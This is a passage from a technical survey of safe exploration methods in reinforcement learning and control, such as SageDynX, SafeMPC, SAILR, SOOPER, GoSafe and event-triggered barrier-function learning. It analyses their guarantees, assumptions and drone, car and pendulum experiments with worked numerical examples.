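4. Otherwise choose a pessimistic policy that satisfies the sampling rule and also serves the task, for instance by staying close to the optimistic trajectory.
5. Execute it until it has produced an informative measurement, refit the model and start again from the current state.

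If the agent can't find an informative plan from its current state, it returns to the safe set and searches from there. Prajapat and colleagues say this rarely happens in practice.

The stopping rule works because the best truly safe policy cannot earn more than the optimistic value, and the adopted policy earns at least the pessimistic value, apart from a small loss while the agent moves to the right starting point. The agent can therefore stop exploring while it still knows little about most of the state space. Suppose the optimistic value is 100 and the tolerance is 5. Once some certified policy guarantees 95, nothing the agent has yet to learn could improve its reward by more than 5, so it has no reason to explore further. If the best certified policy guarantees only 60, the gap may exist because there is a better route or only because the agent is uncertain about the present one, and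 the next measurements help determine which.

### Drone and car experiments

Prajapat and colleagues compared SageDynX with two baselines in simulation, with ten random seeds each. One baseline used only the initial data. The other, like ActSafe but without resets, explored first and pursued the reward afterwards. They measured regret as the accumulated difference in position from an agent that knew the dynamics exactly.

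The drone has six state variables and two propellers, and must trace a heart shape in a constant wind. The car has four state variables and must follow a line around an elliptical track without leaving the track. In both tasks, SageDynX had about a tenth of the baselines' regret. It strayed from the best trajectory at first to collect data, but soon followed it closely. The experiments showed no constraint violations. Computing one control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor with a graphics card. This is shorter than the car's 60-millisecond time step, so the method can run in real time at this scale.

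The size of the advantage over the two-stage baseline depends partly on how the experimenters set up that baseline. Its first stage explored without regard to the task for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car, accumulating regret throughout. A shorter first stage might have led to less regret.

The experiments also provide little evidence about deadlock, because the agents started with information that a deadlocked agent lacks. The drone's initial data came from a grid over the whole permitted range of states and inputs. The car's 64 initial points lay near its starting state, but its model consisted of nine fixed functions with unknown coefficients, so a measurement anywhere improved its predictions everywhere. According to Yang and colleagues, growth requires a link between visited and unvisited states, and this model provides a very strong one. A harder test would give the agent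 a kernel with a short length scale and data only from its safe seed.

The implementation also differs from the theory in other ways. It checked each plan against only 15 models drawn at random from the calibrated set, and left out the extra safety distance the theory requires for such a sample. It also optimised fixed input sequences instead of policies that react to the state. Because of these differences, the theory does not guarantee the absence of violations observed in the experiments.

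### How much data any method needs

Prajapat and colleagues also ask whether a cleverer algorithm could manage with far fewer measurements. They prove lower bounds for any algorithm that comes within a tolerance proportional to ε of the best reward with high probability. With d state variables, noise variance s² and norm bound B, the number of samples must grow at least like

(s²/ε²) · (log(B/ε))^(d/2) for the squared exponential kernel

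(s²/ε²) · (B/ε)^(d/ν) for the Matérn kernel

where ν sets how smooth the functions of the Matérn kernel are. For the squared exponential kernel, SageDynX needs at most on the order of (1/ε²) · (log(1/ε))^(2d) samples, so the two bounds differ only in the exponent of the logarithm. For the Matérn kernel the gap is larger.

With d = 4, B = 1 and ν = 2.5, halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the lower bound by about 7 for the squared exponential kernel and 12 for the Matérn kernel. It multiplies SageDynX's upper bound for the squared exponential kernel by about 33. With six state variables, the lower bound for the Matérn kernel grows by a factor of 21. Every method therefore needs a lot of data to be precise in many dimensions if the dynamics are rough.

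The proof uses a simple system in which the next state depends only on the input and the reward is the state itself. Finding the best policy then means finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy measurements, so known lower bounds for that problem apply. The exponent in this construction is the number of inputs, although the theorem states it as the number of state variables.

No safety constraint is active in this system. Learning would be just as hard for an agent free to go anywhere, so the bounds do not show how much harder it is to learn while staying safe. They do show that an agent that escapes deadlock by collecting data still faces the ordinary difficulty of learning a function. The added difficulty from caution could lie in the constants of the upper bound, which the comparison leaves out.

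### What the guarantee assumes

These constants depend on the horizon. To guarantee a tolerance ε on the policies, the agent has to learn the dynamics to a finer tolerance ε_d, and to achieve that it has to count measurements as informative down to a still finer width ε_c. Both steps bring in the sum S. For a system without disturbances, with L_w = 0.1, policies whose own Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and the 31-step horizon of the experiments, the formulas give:

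| Lipschitz constant L | ε_d as a multiple of ε_c | ε as a multiple of ε_c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 75 |
| 1.0 | 19 | 14,000 |
| 1.2 | 1,100 | 52 million |

The bound on the number of iterations grows with 1/ε_c², so at L = 1 it is about 200 million times what it would be if ε_c could equal ε, which is too large to be practical. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that the bound grows exponentially for L above 1, and note that earlier work on learning without constraints obtained bounds polynomial in the horizon. That work assumes that even the worst policy has a bounded cost, which for linear systems with quadratic costs means L is below 1. In that case, the bound from Prajapat and colleagues is also polynomial. An engineer can therefore improve the guarantee considerably by first adding a feedback controller that makes nearby trajectories converge.

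The same sums amplify disturbances. With L = 1 and the other values as before, the smallest ε that the theorem can guarantee is about 14,000 times η. In an additional test with a pendulum, the disturbances were at most 0.001, which would give an ε of about 14. The pendulum's angle may vary by only 3.3 radians in total, so no policy could stay that far from the limits, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. These constants are illustrative, not measured on the pendulum, but they show why the theorem explains little of the experiments' good results. Prajapat and colleagues concede that planning for the largest possible disturbance may be too conservative, and suggest accepting a small probability of violation instead.

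The safe seed must meet stricter conditions than in SafeOpt. Under every model in the calibrated set, some known policy must keep the agent in the seed despite all disturbances, and the agent must be able to steer between any two states in it within a fixed time. The agent in the one-dimensional wall example would fail the first condition because, before it has any data, the drift could be stronger than its strongest input. Such an agent needs prior data or a stronger motor before the theorem applies. SageDynX also requires the agent to know the dynamics inside the seed to within ε_c from the start.

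The truly safe policies must also form a connected set, or the guarantee covers only the part connected to what the agent can already certify. This still allows two safe policies with no safe policy halfway between them, as long as other safe policies connect them. For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the agent can reach both policies from the policy of stopping in front of the obstacle by driving a little further each time. A motorcycle that has to jump a ditch does not meet the condition, because it is safe if it stops before the edge or goes fast enough to clear the gap, but every policy in between ends in the ditch.

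Safety is guaranteed for all time, but near-optimal reward is guaranteed for only H steps, and the policy must return to the safe set by the end of them. For the drone, 31 steps last 3.1 seconds. Its safe set includes hovering at any permitted position, so it can make many short flights in succession. An agent whose only safe place is a charging station could explore only as far as it can travel and return within the horizon. A longer horizon would extend its range, but would also increase S exponentially whenever L + L_w is above 1.

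## Fallback policies that extend where the agent may go

A barrier filter accepts an input only if it is safe despite any errors the model may have. An agent with a fallback policy can use a weaker test and take an action if the fallback could rescue it from every state the action might lead to, even though nobody can certify what the learning policy would do afterwards. The agent can therefore collect data in more states, because it only needs to know how to get out of them.

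An emergency reverse lets the agent on the line get much closer to the wall. With inputs of at most 1 and a possible drift of 1.5, the filter kept it 1.5 away forever. The emergency reverse, u = −2, is available only to the fallback and moves the agent away from the wall at 0.5 per second even against the worst drift. If the agent chooses an input ten times per second, it may apply u = 1 as long as the worst possible next position, x + 0.1 · (1 + 1.5), is at most 1. This holds up to x = 0.75, so in its first episode the agent can measure the drift at positions up to 0.25 from the wall, without any extrapolation. A barrier condition with α(h) = 10h would permit the same inputs, but without the emergency reverse the agent would have no certified input in the last 0.05 before the wall.

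In this example, a single input returns the agent to safety from any state. Usually a rescue takes many steps through states the agent does not know well, and the agent has to predict each of those states.

### Planning the way back

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, make the agent plan its own rescue at every step. Their agent has a rough prior model of its dynamics and learns the model's error with a Gaussian process. It also starts with a safe region and a controller that keeps it there, which for a car could mean driving slowly in the middle of the lane. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, repeats the following steps:

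1. Plan T steps ahead, and compute for each step an ellipsoid that contains the state under every model in the calibrated set.
2. Accept the plan only if all the ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last one lies inside the safe region.
3. Carry out the first step of the plan, observe the new state and plan again.
4. If no acceptable plan turns up, continue with the previous one, and switch to the safe controller when it ends.

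The agent therefore always has a certified return path to the safe region, even when the planner fails. Koller and colleagues prove that an agent starting in the safe region satisfies all constraints forever with probability at least 1 − δ. They do not prove that their agent eventually explores everything it could. Prajapat and colleagues do prove this for SageDynX, which also plans return paths.

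Keeping the ellipsoids small is difficult. At each step the dynamics stretch the previous ellipsoid, and the algorithm adds βσ at its centre plus terms for how much the model's error and the curvature of the prior model may vary across it. Suppose each step multiplies the possible deviation by 1.5 and adds 0.1. After one to five steps the deviation is 0.1, 0.25, 0.48, 0.81 and 1.22. If the safe region extends 0.5 to either side of the target, the agent can plan at most three steps. Koller and colleagues therefore plan feedback controllers, which correct deviations as they arise. If feedback reduces the factor from 1.5 to 0.5, the deviation never exceeds 0.2. But the corrections must respect the input limits, so a weak motor restricts how much feedback can help.

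The test of SafeMPC used a simulated pendulum like the one for the Lyapunov method, with the same errors in the prior model. The agent began with 25 measurements from the safe region. In each of 300 iterations, it chose the state and input with the largest σ from which it could plan a way back. With T = 1, the agent could go only one step outside the safe region, and the information it gained soon levelled off. T = 4 worked best. With T = 5, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that exploration was slow at first.

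In this experiment the agent could start each iteration in any state. Koller and colleagues also ran it for 200 steps without resets, and T = 4 again gave the most information. In the runs without resets, they tried adding a second trajectory to each plan. This trajectory was chosen to reach informative states, using approximate predictions, and did not have to be safe. Only its first input had to match that of the certified return plan. Adding it increased the information gained at every horizon except T = 1, probably because the agent could head for places before it could certify the whole trip there. These experiments used β = 2, so the safety theorem does not strictly cover them. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and Turchetta, 2019), a longer version of the work, adds a second way to propagate uncertainty and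 a reinforcement learning task.

Backup control barrier functions build the same idea into a safety filter. The filter simulates a backup policy from the current state and sets h to the smallest safety value it finds. These values cover each point on the simulated trajectory and how far inside a small set the trajectory ends, where the backup is safe forever. Engineers then don't have to find h by hand, but a poor backup policy gives a small safe set. Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train the backup policy to try to enlarge the safe set without any violations during training. The simulation needs a model, so an agent that is still learning its dynamics would have to add a margin along the whole simulated trajectory, as SafeMPC does.

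### Interventions and emergency stops

An agent can also use a fallback without planning a way back, if it can estimate how likely the fallback is to fail. SAILR, the algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), estimates the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the fallback policy, and the same probability if it follows the fallback from the start. The fallback takes over if the first probability exceeds the second by more than a threshold η.

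Many earlier methods limit the probability of failure. If the limit is 10% and the agent reaches a state where even the backup fails 30% of the time, such a rule may block every action, even though the backup is of little use there. SAILR instead lets the agent try any action that is at most slightly more dangerous than the backup. The backup has to be safe only from the starting states.

SAILR treats a takeover as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1. It can then use any standard algorithm for unconstrained problems, and the trained policy should be safe even without the backup. Wagener and colleagues prove that the agent's failure probability during training exceeds the estimate for the backup by at most η/(1 − ρ), plus a similar term for errors in the estimates. The discount factor ρ reduces the weight of later rewards and costs with each step. With ρ = 0.99, a threshold η of 0.001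 adds up to 10 percentage points, and a threshold of 0.01 adds up to 100, which makes the bound meaningless.

In tests on a simulated point robot and a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, SAILR had far fewer safety violations during training than three constrained algorithms. On the half-cheetah, it reduced violations by orders of magnitude and reached a final reward comparable to that of Constrained Policy Optimization. One simple intervention rule prevented every violation while the half-cheetah trained, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without the backup. The researchers suspect that this rule blocked every action in some states. An agent that reaches such a state is penalized whatever it does, so it may accept the penalty in exchange for the rewards it earns on the way there.

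*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) requires safety at every step and uses a simple fallback, an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state. The paper's algorithm, MASE, permits an action only if the upper confidence bound on the action's safety cost is below the limit. If no action passes, the agent stops and starts a new episode. In grid worlds and the robot simulations of the Safety Gym benchmark, MASE performed better than earlier algorithms and never violated a constraint.

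The stop must work from every state, which is a strong assumption. It holds for a toy robot that a person can lift out of a maze, but not for a drone in flight, which nobody can stop in mid-air and put back on its pad. Wachi and colleagues recognise that stops can be too expensive in hazardous places. The agent would then have to learn a policy for returning by itself, which they leave to future work.

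### A fallback with a cost budget

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* introduces SOOPER (safe online optimism for pessimistic expansion in RL), whose fallback is a complete policy for the task. The engineer trains this policy in a simulator or on recorded data and makes it cautious enough to satisfy the constraint on the real system, though it may perform the task badly.

The constraint is a limit d on the expected total cost of an episode, with later costs discounted by ρ. At step t, SOOPER lets the learning policy take action u in state x only if

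cost so far + ρᵗ · Q(x,u) < d

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes u and then follows the fallback. SOOPER computes it by predicting the trajectory with the mean model and assigning each step a cost of c + λ‖σ‖, where c is the ordinary cost and λ‖σ‖ is a penalty for uncertainty. For a large enough λ, the penalty covers the difference in predicted cost between the mean model and the worst model in the calibrated set. If the test fails, the agent follows the fallback for the rest of the episode.

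Suppose the budget is 10, ρ is 0.9, and the agent has incurred a cost of 3 in five steps. Future costs are now multiplied by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If Q is 8, the total is 7.7 and the agent may continue, but if Q is 13, the total is 10.7 and the fallback takes over. The less cost the agent incurs early on, the more of the budget it has left for exploring later.

The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. As with ActSafe, the limit applies to an average, not to each step, so a single episode can exceed the budget, and the agent may enter a forbidden state if the cost of doing so fits within the budget. Setting d to zero would make the test fail at the first step of every episode, because Q is never negative, so it does not turn the budget into a strict constraint.

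Between episodes, SOOPER trains the learning policy in its own model, where accidents do no harm. A simulated episode ends when the test would call the fallback, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. If that estimate is 40, the agent learns to take a permitted route worth 60, but to let the fallback take over when its best alternative is worth 30. The agent could not make this comparison if it received a fixed penalty instead, such as SAILR's −1.

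The learning policy also receives a bonus proportional to ‖σ‖ at every step. The proof requires one term that makes the agent explore for reward and another that makes it enlarge the set of permitted policies. Both are multiples of ‖σ‖, so SOOPER adds them into a single bonus and does not need a separate exploration stage like ActSafe's.

### What the regret bound requires

Because SOOPER pursues reward from the first episode, the paper can bound the regret of the whole learning period. This is the total difference in reward between the policies the agent ran and the best safe policy. Over N episodes it grows at most in proportion to

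γ^(7/2) · √N

where γ is the information gain for about N log N measurements. For the squared exponential kernel γ grows only like a power of log N, so the average regret per episode goes to zero. The result is much weaker for Matérn kernels. With the best known growth rate of γ in d dimensions, N^(d/(2ν+d)) up to logarithms, the bound grows more slowly than N only if the smoothness ν is greater than 3d. With four state variables and one input, ν would have to exceed 15, and engineers commonly use 2.5 or less.

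The bound also assumes that from every state the fallback's future cost is no higher than the best safe policy's. A fallback trained only near the usual route could easily violate this condition elsewhere. SOOPER then converges to the best policy among those from which the fallback can still take over and stay within the budget. An incompetent fallback therefore limits where the agent may go, even if the agent collects more data.

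The theoretical value of the penalty λ can also be too large to be practical. It is ρ/(1 − ρ) · (1 + √n) · β/s, multiplied by the largest possible cost per step (or the bound on the kernel, if that is greater), where n is the number of state variables and s is the standard deviation of the noise. With ρ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2, s = 0.1 and a largest cost of 1, λ is about 5,900. With a budget of 10, ‖σ‖ would then have to average below 0.00002 along the fallback's path, which would take tens of millions of measurements at every point. An agent with this λ would hand over to the fallback immediately in almost every episode. The experiments test the design but not the theorem, because they tune λ to a smaller value and use a neural network ensemble instead of a Gaussian process.

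### Benchmarks and a race car

The researchers trained fallbacks for five simulated tasks with slightly wrong dynamics, such as a pole of the wrong length, and then let SOOPER learn with the correct dynamics. They compared it with SAILR and two constrained algorithms that do not guarantee safety during learning, all starting from the same policy. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. Where another algorithm also stayed within the budget, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more.

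In further tests on a cart that has to swing up a pole while staying within position limits, average regret was lowest with an intermediate bonus. When the bonus was too small, the agent explored too little and failed to enlarge the safe region. Too large a bonus made it lose reward by exploring too much, though this mattered less the longer it trained. This is fairly direct evidence that a fallback does not prevent an exploration deadlock by itself, because the agent could have collected more data safely but the reward alone gave it no incentive to do so.

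Ending simulated episodes at a takeover also mattered, because otherwise nothing in simulated training showed the agent that the fallback would step in. Without this rule, the agent kept incurring high costs on the pole task and a simulated race car, and it did not reach the best safe performance. It needed the fallback less and less often when the rule was in place.

SOOPER also trained a policy on a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tires. The fallback came from a simulator. Over five random seeds, the car eventually earned roughly twice the fallback's reward and stayed within the cost budget throughout. A second trial, with a fallback trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, also improved the reward without exceeding the budget. The cost of hitting a tire grew with the car's kinetic energy, so the car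 could touch a tire gently and still satisfy the constraint, whereas a delivery robot among pedestrians would need a stricter constraint.

### Trying settings that nobody has certified

SafeOpt cannot cross a gap of unsafe settings. *GoSafe* lets the agent try an uncertified setting as long as it can still switch to a safe one before anything goes wrong. This is possible because a robot trial takes time and a computer can monitor the robot's state throughout.

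GoSafe learns which combinations of controller setting and starting state are safe. While trying a new setting, it checks whether the robot is still in a state from which a known safe setting would keep it safe. If the robot is about to leave these states, GoSafe switches to a suitable safe setting. If the trial ends without a switch, the new setting was safe from that starting state, and ordinary local exploration can continue from that setting.

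In the *BOATS* demonstration, SafeOpt never reached the best setting, 14. A search of this kind could try 14 directly, without trying the unsafe settings in between, provided that some setting from the lower safe range could rescue the system if 14 turned out to be bad. A later algorithm, GoSafeOpt (Sukhija et al., 2023), adapts the approach to larger systems.

The method can find safe settings that are separated from the known safe ones by unsafe settings, but it cannot do the same for states. The motorcycle that has to jump a ditch cannot be rescued once it is in the air, so no fallback makes it safe to try a speed that might not carry it across.

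### How a fallback can stop exploration

Suppose a robot explores a corridor and knows the first five metres well. Its fallback drives it back to the entrance. The robot cannot rule out that the floor is slippery at six metres, so the pessimistic cost of driving back from there exceeds the budget. In every episode, the fallback therefore takes over at five metres and returns the robot through places it has already measured. Each takeover cuts off the part of the trajectory that would have been informative, so the robot learns nothing about the sixth metre and stays in an exploration deadlock despite having a working fallback.

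In SafeMPC this happens when the agent can't plan far enough ahead, as with T = 1 in the pendulum experiment. Koller and colleagues suggest starting with a short horizon and lengthening it when the information gain levels off, but they did not test this.

SAILR can make the deadlock worse, because the learning policy gets no data from after the takeover and the penalty trains it to avoid the place where the takeover happened. Wagener and colleagues show that the trained policy can fall short of the best safe policy by up to 2/(1 − ρ) times the (discounted) probability that the backup would interrupt that best policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ρ is 0.99, no policy can have a return above 100. An interruption probability of 10% may then reduce the return by up to 20, and at 50% the bound allows a loss of 100, so it guarantees nothing. Their remedy is to keep improving the estimates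 behind the intervention rule with the new data, so that the backup takes over less often. This step is optional, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* objects that Wagener and colleagues give no conditions under which the interruptions would eventually stop.

MASE sets the penalty for a stop at c/Γ, where c is a constant and Γ is the smallest uncertainty about the safety cost among the actions available in the blocked state. With c = 1, the penalty is 2 if Γ is 0.5, but 100 if Γ is 0.01. An early stop, which may have been unnecessary, therefore discourages the agent only a little. MASE also recalculates old penalties as its model improves, so the agent doesn't keep avoiding a place because of an outdated estimate. But the agent stops before it tries any action in the blocked state, so it can learn about that state only by extrapolating from others.

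GoSafe has a similar difficulty with interrupted trials. It switches to a safe setting when the robot is about to leave the states from which a rescue is known to work, so a switch does not show that the setting being tested was dangerous. The trial may get further once local exploration has added more of these states.

A more capable backup, of the kind Rabiee and Safari aim for, also extends where the agent may go. If the robot in the corridor learns to drive back slowly enough not to skid, it can go to six metres without knowing any more about the floor.

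SOOPER also learns from what happens after a takeover. It keeps the data from the whole episode, including the fallback's path, where the test needs uncertainty to shrink. If the robot had never driven back from five metres, the first takeover would make the estimate for the next one less pessimistic. The sixth metre is harder to learn about, because a fallback that always does the same thing never goes there. The proof therefore requires a fallback that varies its actions at random, so that it sometimes takes the action the learning policy was not allowed to take.

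The regret bound depends heavily on how often this happens. It contains a factor of exp(D²/(2a²)), where D is the width of the range of inputs and a is the standard deviation of the fallback's random variation before the limits cut it off. For one input between −1 and 1, this factor is about 3,000 if a is 0.5, and about 5 · 10²¹ if a is 0.2. For a fallback with little variation, the theorem guarantees escape only after a time far too long to be useful. In practice, the agent has to rely on its model to extrapolate from the fifth metre to the sixth.

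The choice of fallback also affects how useful the data are. In one test, a simulated robot had to find a goal half the original size. SOOPER's fallback was a policy trained on the original goal, while SAILR's was a hand-written policy that braked. Both algorithms began with the same learning policy and satisfied the constraint, but SAILR learned more slowly. After a takeover, a robot that brakes collects hardly any new data, while one that keeps heading for the goal still collects data relevant to the task. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so the braking may not explain the whole difference in learning speed.

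## Measurements triggered when safe inputs are running out

When a filter rejects every input, an agent can switch to a fallback policy. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), for instance, a quadrotor with uncertain parameters switches to a known backup controller. An agent without such a controller has to recover its permitted inputs by learning. The methods in this section monitor the tightened barrier condition and take a measurement when it is close to ruling out every input.

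### Why ordinary driving gives no data on braking

Suppose that near some state a car's response to the input u is a + bu, where a is the effect of the drift and b the effect of the input. Both are unknown, and each has a prior variance of 1. The car cruises with u = 1 and measures its response a thousand times with negligible noise, which determines a + b almost exactly. Predicting the response to braking with u = −1 requires a − b. The variance of a − b is still 2, as it was before the measurements, because with equal prior variances a + b carries no information about a − b. A single measurement at u = −1 would reduce that variance to almost zero.

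Castañeda and colleagues point out that an agent with several inputs collects data mainly along the input directions its task calls for, so the uncertainty stays high in the others, possibly including the one that raises h. Far from the edge of the safe set, the barrier condition does not restrict the agent, so the task alone determines its inputs.

### A test for a usable direction

Let w be the vector of estimated effects on h' per unit of each input, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the errors in w. If the agent applies an input of size a in the direction e, the predicted h' changes by a(w·e), and for large a the uncertainty margin grows like aβ√(eᵀΣe). Some large enough input in that direction (or the opposite one) therefore passes the tightened condition if

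|w·e| > β√(eᵀΣe)

In other words, the agent's control over h has to grow faster than its uncertainty. Such a direction exists exactly when the smallest eigenvalue λ of the matrix

β²Σ − wwᵀ

is negative, and the eigenvector that belongs to λ is a direction that works.

For a car of 1,650 kilograms with h = z − 1.8v, each newton of braking raises h' by about 0.0011. If the error in this number is at most 0.0005, each additional newton adds at least 0.0006, and the car can satisfy any condition by braking hard enough. If the error could be 0.0015, each additional newton might lower h' by 0.0004, so braking harder would make the worst case worse.

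Now suppose the car can also steer. Steering has no effect on the gap, so w = (0, 2) in suitable units. Let β be 2, and let the variances be 0.01 for steering and 4 for braking. The matrix has diagonal entries 0.04 and 12, so λ is 0.04 and the car has no usable direction, however accurately the effect of steering is known. If data on the brakes reduce the braking variance to 0.25, the entries become 0.04 and −3, and the test succeeds.

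The filter may still permit an input when λ is positive, because doing nothing may be safe enough. Castañeda and colleagues don't want to rely on this, since the agent may reach a state where it has to act.

### The trigger and its guarantee

Their algorithm runs the following loop:

1. Compute λ at the current state.
2. If λ is below a threshold slightly less than zero, apply the filter's input as usual.
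3. Otherwise apply a large enough input along the eigenvector, with the sign that raises h, then measure the response and add it to the data.
4. Also take a measurement at regular intervals, whatever λ is, to make the controller less cautious.

Because the threshold is below zero, the agent measures while it still has a usable direction. The input it applies in step 3 therefore passes the tightened condition, so collecting the data adds no risk. The measurement reduces uncertainty in the direction the agent may need later, which lowers λ again.

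Castañeda and colleagues prove that an agent starting in the safe set stays there with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that h is a valid barrier function for the true dynamics, that λ is negative at the start, and that the input affects h' directly at every state. It also assumes that the estimate w never becomes zero during the run, and that no new measurement makes w perpendicular to the direction the agent has just tried. An engineer can't check the last two conditions in advance, because they depend on data the agent hasn't collected yet.

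The proof relies on large inputs. A larger input reveals more about w, so some size is always enough to make λ negative again. But nothing limits that size, and a real car may not be able to brake that hard.

### The cruise-control test

Castañeda and colleagues simulated a car that starts at 20 metres per second, 100 metres behind another car driving at a constant 14 metres per second. Its target speed is 24 metres per second, and it must keep a gap of at least 1.8v metres, where v is its speed. It starts with no data and a nominal model that has the wrong mass and rolling resistance.

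With the full algorithm, the car stayed safe. Without the triggered measurements, it still collected data at regular intervals, but λ soon became positive. When the car came close enough for the barrier condition to matter, the filter had no permitted input and the car violated the safe distance. This shows that collecting data regularly was not enough when the data came from the wrong inputs. A filter that relied on the nominal model also failed.

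The triggered measurements interrupted the drive, since the car sometimes braked on an open road just to learn how its brakes worked. When the researchers gave it a prior data set that already covered braking, it needed none of these interruptions. The simulation is also an easy case for the method. With a single input, all the directions lie on one line, so the simulation does not show how well the eigenvalue test finds a safe direction among many.

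### How hard the agent has to brake

Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, object that this guarantee may require arbitrarily large inputs and does not rule out infinitely many measurements in a finite time. They address both problems for a narrower class of systems:

x' = Ax + b(f(x) + g(x)u)

The matrix A and the vector b are known, and u is a single number. The functions f and g are unknown, but g is never below a known positive number g₀. For a car, this means that the direction of the brakes' effect and a lower limit on its strength are known.

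The agent decides when to measure by tracking the ratio of the estimated g to its uncertainty, μ_g/(βσ_g). A ratio above 1 means the estimate is larger than the possible error. For a single input, checking this is essentially the same as checking that λ is negative. When the ratio falls to a lower threshold (1.2 in the simulation), the agent takes a measurement that should raise it to at least an upper threshold (1.7). If the filter's input is too small to be informative, the agent increases it in the safe direction.

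The required size follows from the formulas for Gaussian processes. If s_f and s_g are the prior standard deviations of f and g, and s is that of the noise, one measurement with input u reduces the variance of g at that state from s_g² to

s_g² · (s_f² + s²)/(s_f² + s² + u²s_g²)

With the simulation's values of 0.1, 0.0004 and 0.01, an input of zero leaves σ_g at 0.0004. An input of 250 newtons reduces it to 0.00028, and 5,000 newtons reduces it to 0.00002. So the agent can calculate in advance how hard it must brake for one measurement to be enough.

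The proof contains a slip here. It requires βσ_g to be at most g₀/1.7 after the measurement and concludes that the ratio is then at least 1.7. But the estimate μ_g may be too low by βσ_g, so this requirement guarantees a ratio of only 0.7, which is below the critical value of 1. Requiring βσ_g to be at most g₀/2.7 repairs the argument but requires harder braking.

The gap between the two thresholds also keeps measurements from following each other too closely. The ratio changes at a limited speed, so it takes a minimum time to fall from the upper threshold to the lower one. A larger gap means larger inputs and fewer measurements, a trade-off that Lederer and colleagues observed in 100 randomised simulations per setting.

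They used the same cruise-control task, but made the effect of the wheel force vary with speed. Their car needed 116 measurements, stopped triggering them after about 13 seconds, and settled just outside the minimum gap of about 25 metres. A version that updated its model at regular intervals, without enlarging the inputs, ran out of permitted inputs after about 6 seconds and then violated the constraint. This agrees with the earlier test, but the two versions again differed both in when they measured and in which inputs they used.

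The theorem guarantees safety with probability 1 − δ for only one interval between measurements, so the guarantee for N intervals together is only 1 − Nδ. With δ = 0.01 and 116 measurements, this bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Lederer and colleagues suggest reducing δ with every measurement so that the sum of the δ values stays small, which causes β to grow slowly.

A computer also has to hold each input for a moment before it can choose the next, so the method adds a second safety margin proportional to the sampling time. With a sampling time of 0.01 seconds, the car triggered 77 measurements and stayed safe, but the measurements kept making it brake, so it never reached its desired speed, even when it was far behind the other car. It also kept a considerably larger gap. At 0.0001 seconds, these effects almost disappeared.

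### Exploring when no input passes

Both methods need a usable direction at the start. Capone and colleagues do without one. Their agent can begin with a model that predicts zero everywhere, and it has no backup controller. At each state it computes a lower and an upper confidence bound on h' for every input. It also relies on some spare control authority: at every state, some input must achieve

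h' ≥ −α(h) + ε

under the true dynamics, for a known ε > 0. The agent doesn't know which input this is. It proceeds as follows:

1. If some input has a lower bound above −α(h) + ε/2, apply the one nearest to the proposed input.
2. Otherwise apply the input with the highest upper bound for a short time Δt.
3. Measure x', refit the model and return to step 1.

Step 2 treats the search for a safe input as a bandit problem, in which an agent looks for the best of many options by trying the one that could turn out best. Here, the agent judges options by their possible values of h' rather than their possible rewards.

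The inputs in step 2 are not certified individually, and some may be wrong. For example, a controller with no data cannot tell which of a car's pedals is the brake. If the limits for accelerating and braking are equal, full throttle and full braking have the same upper bound, so the controller may select full throttle. At 7 metres per second squared and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, h falls by about 0.0002 in 10⁻⁵ seconds. The measurement then indicates that the controller probably selected the wrong pedal. The car stays safe because each mistake is short and the number of mistakes is limited.

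Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023) presented an earlier version of the method in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*. They openly describe this choice as putting exploration before safety while the filter has no solution. The later paper argues that the inputs should be acceptable to the machine because they are the safest from an optimistic point of view. That is plausible once the agent has some data, but not for the first few inputs.

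### Why the measurements end before the boundary

The number of exploratory measurements is limited because each one has to be informative. When the agent explores, every input has a lower bound of at most −α(h) + ε/2. The input it picks has an upper bound of at least −α(h) + ε, since the best input really achieves that much and the agent picks the highest upper bound. The two bounds for the chosen input are therefore at least ε/2 apart. The distance between them is 2L_hβσ, where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h and σ combines the uncertainty of all components of x'. So every exploratory measurement has

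σ ≥ ε/(4L_hβ)

The usual information argument then says that this cannot happen indefinitely. The agent has finished after at most N measurements, where N is a number that satisfies

N > 32β²L_h² · (sum of γ over the components)/(ε² · ln(1 + 1/s²))

It remains to show that the agent is still inside the safe set by then. Assume that α(h) is at least ε at the start. While the filter has a solution, it raises h whenever α(h) is below ε/2, so only the exploratory inputs can push α(h) from ε/2 down to zero. Let K be the fastest rate at which α(h) can change, which is the Lipschitz constant of α times L_h times the highest possible speed of the state. N exploratory steps lower α(h) by at most KNΔt, up to rounding at the ends, and this is less than ε/2 if

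Δt < ε/(2KN)

The preprint of the 2025 paper gives the condition as a lower limit on Δt instead of an upper limit, and leaves out the 2. This must be a mistake, because the last step of the proof works only with the upper limit and the discussion of the theorem recommends frequent sampling. The 2023 version also gives an upper limit, which it calculates by dividing the distance to the boundary by the top speed and by the number of measurements.

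In that version, the sampling interval is proportional to h when the filter fails, so an agent whose filter fails very near the boundary needs extremely fast sampling. The extra ε/2 in the newer filter makes the agent start exploring earlier, so one fixed interval is short enough everywhere.

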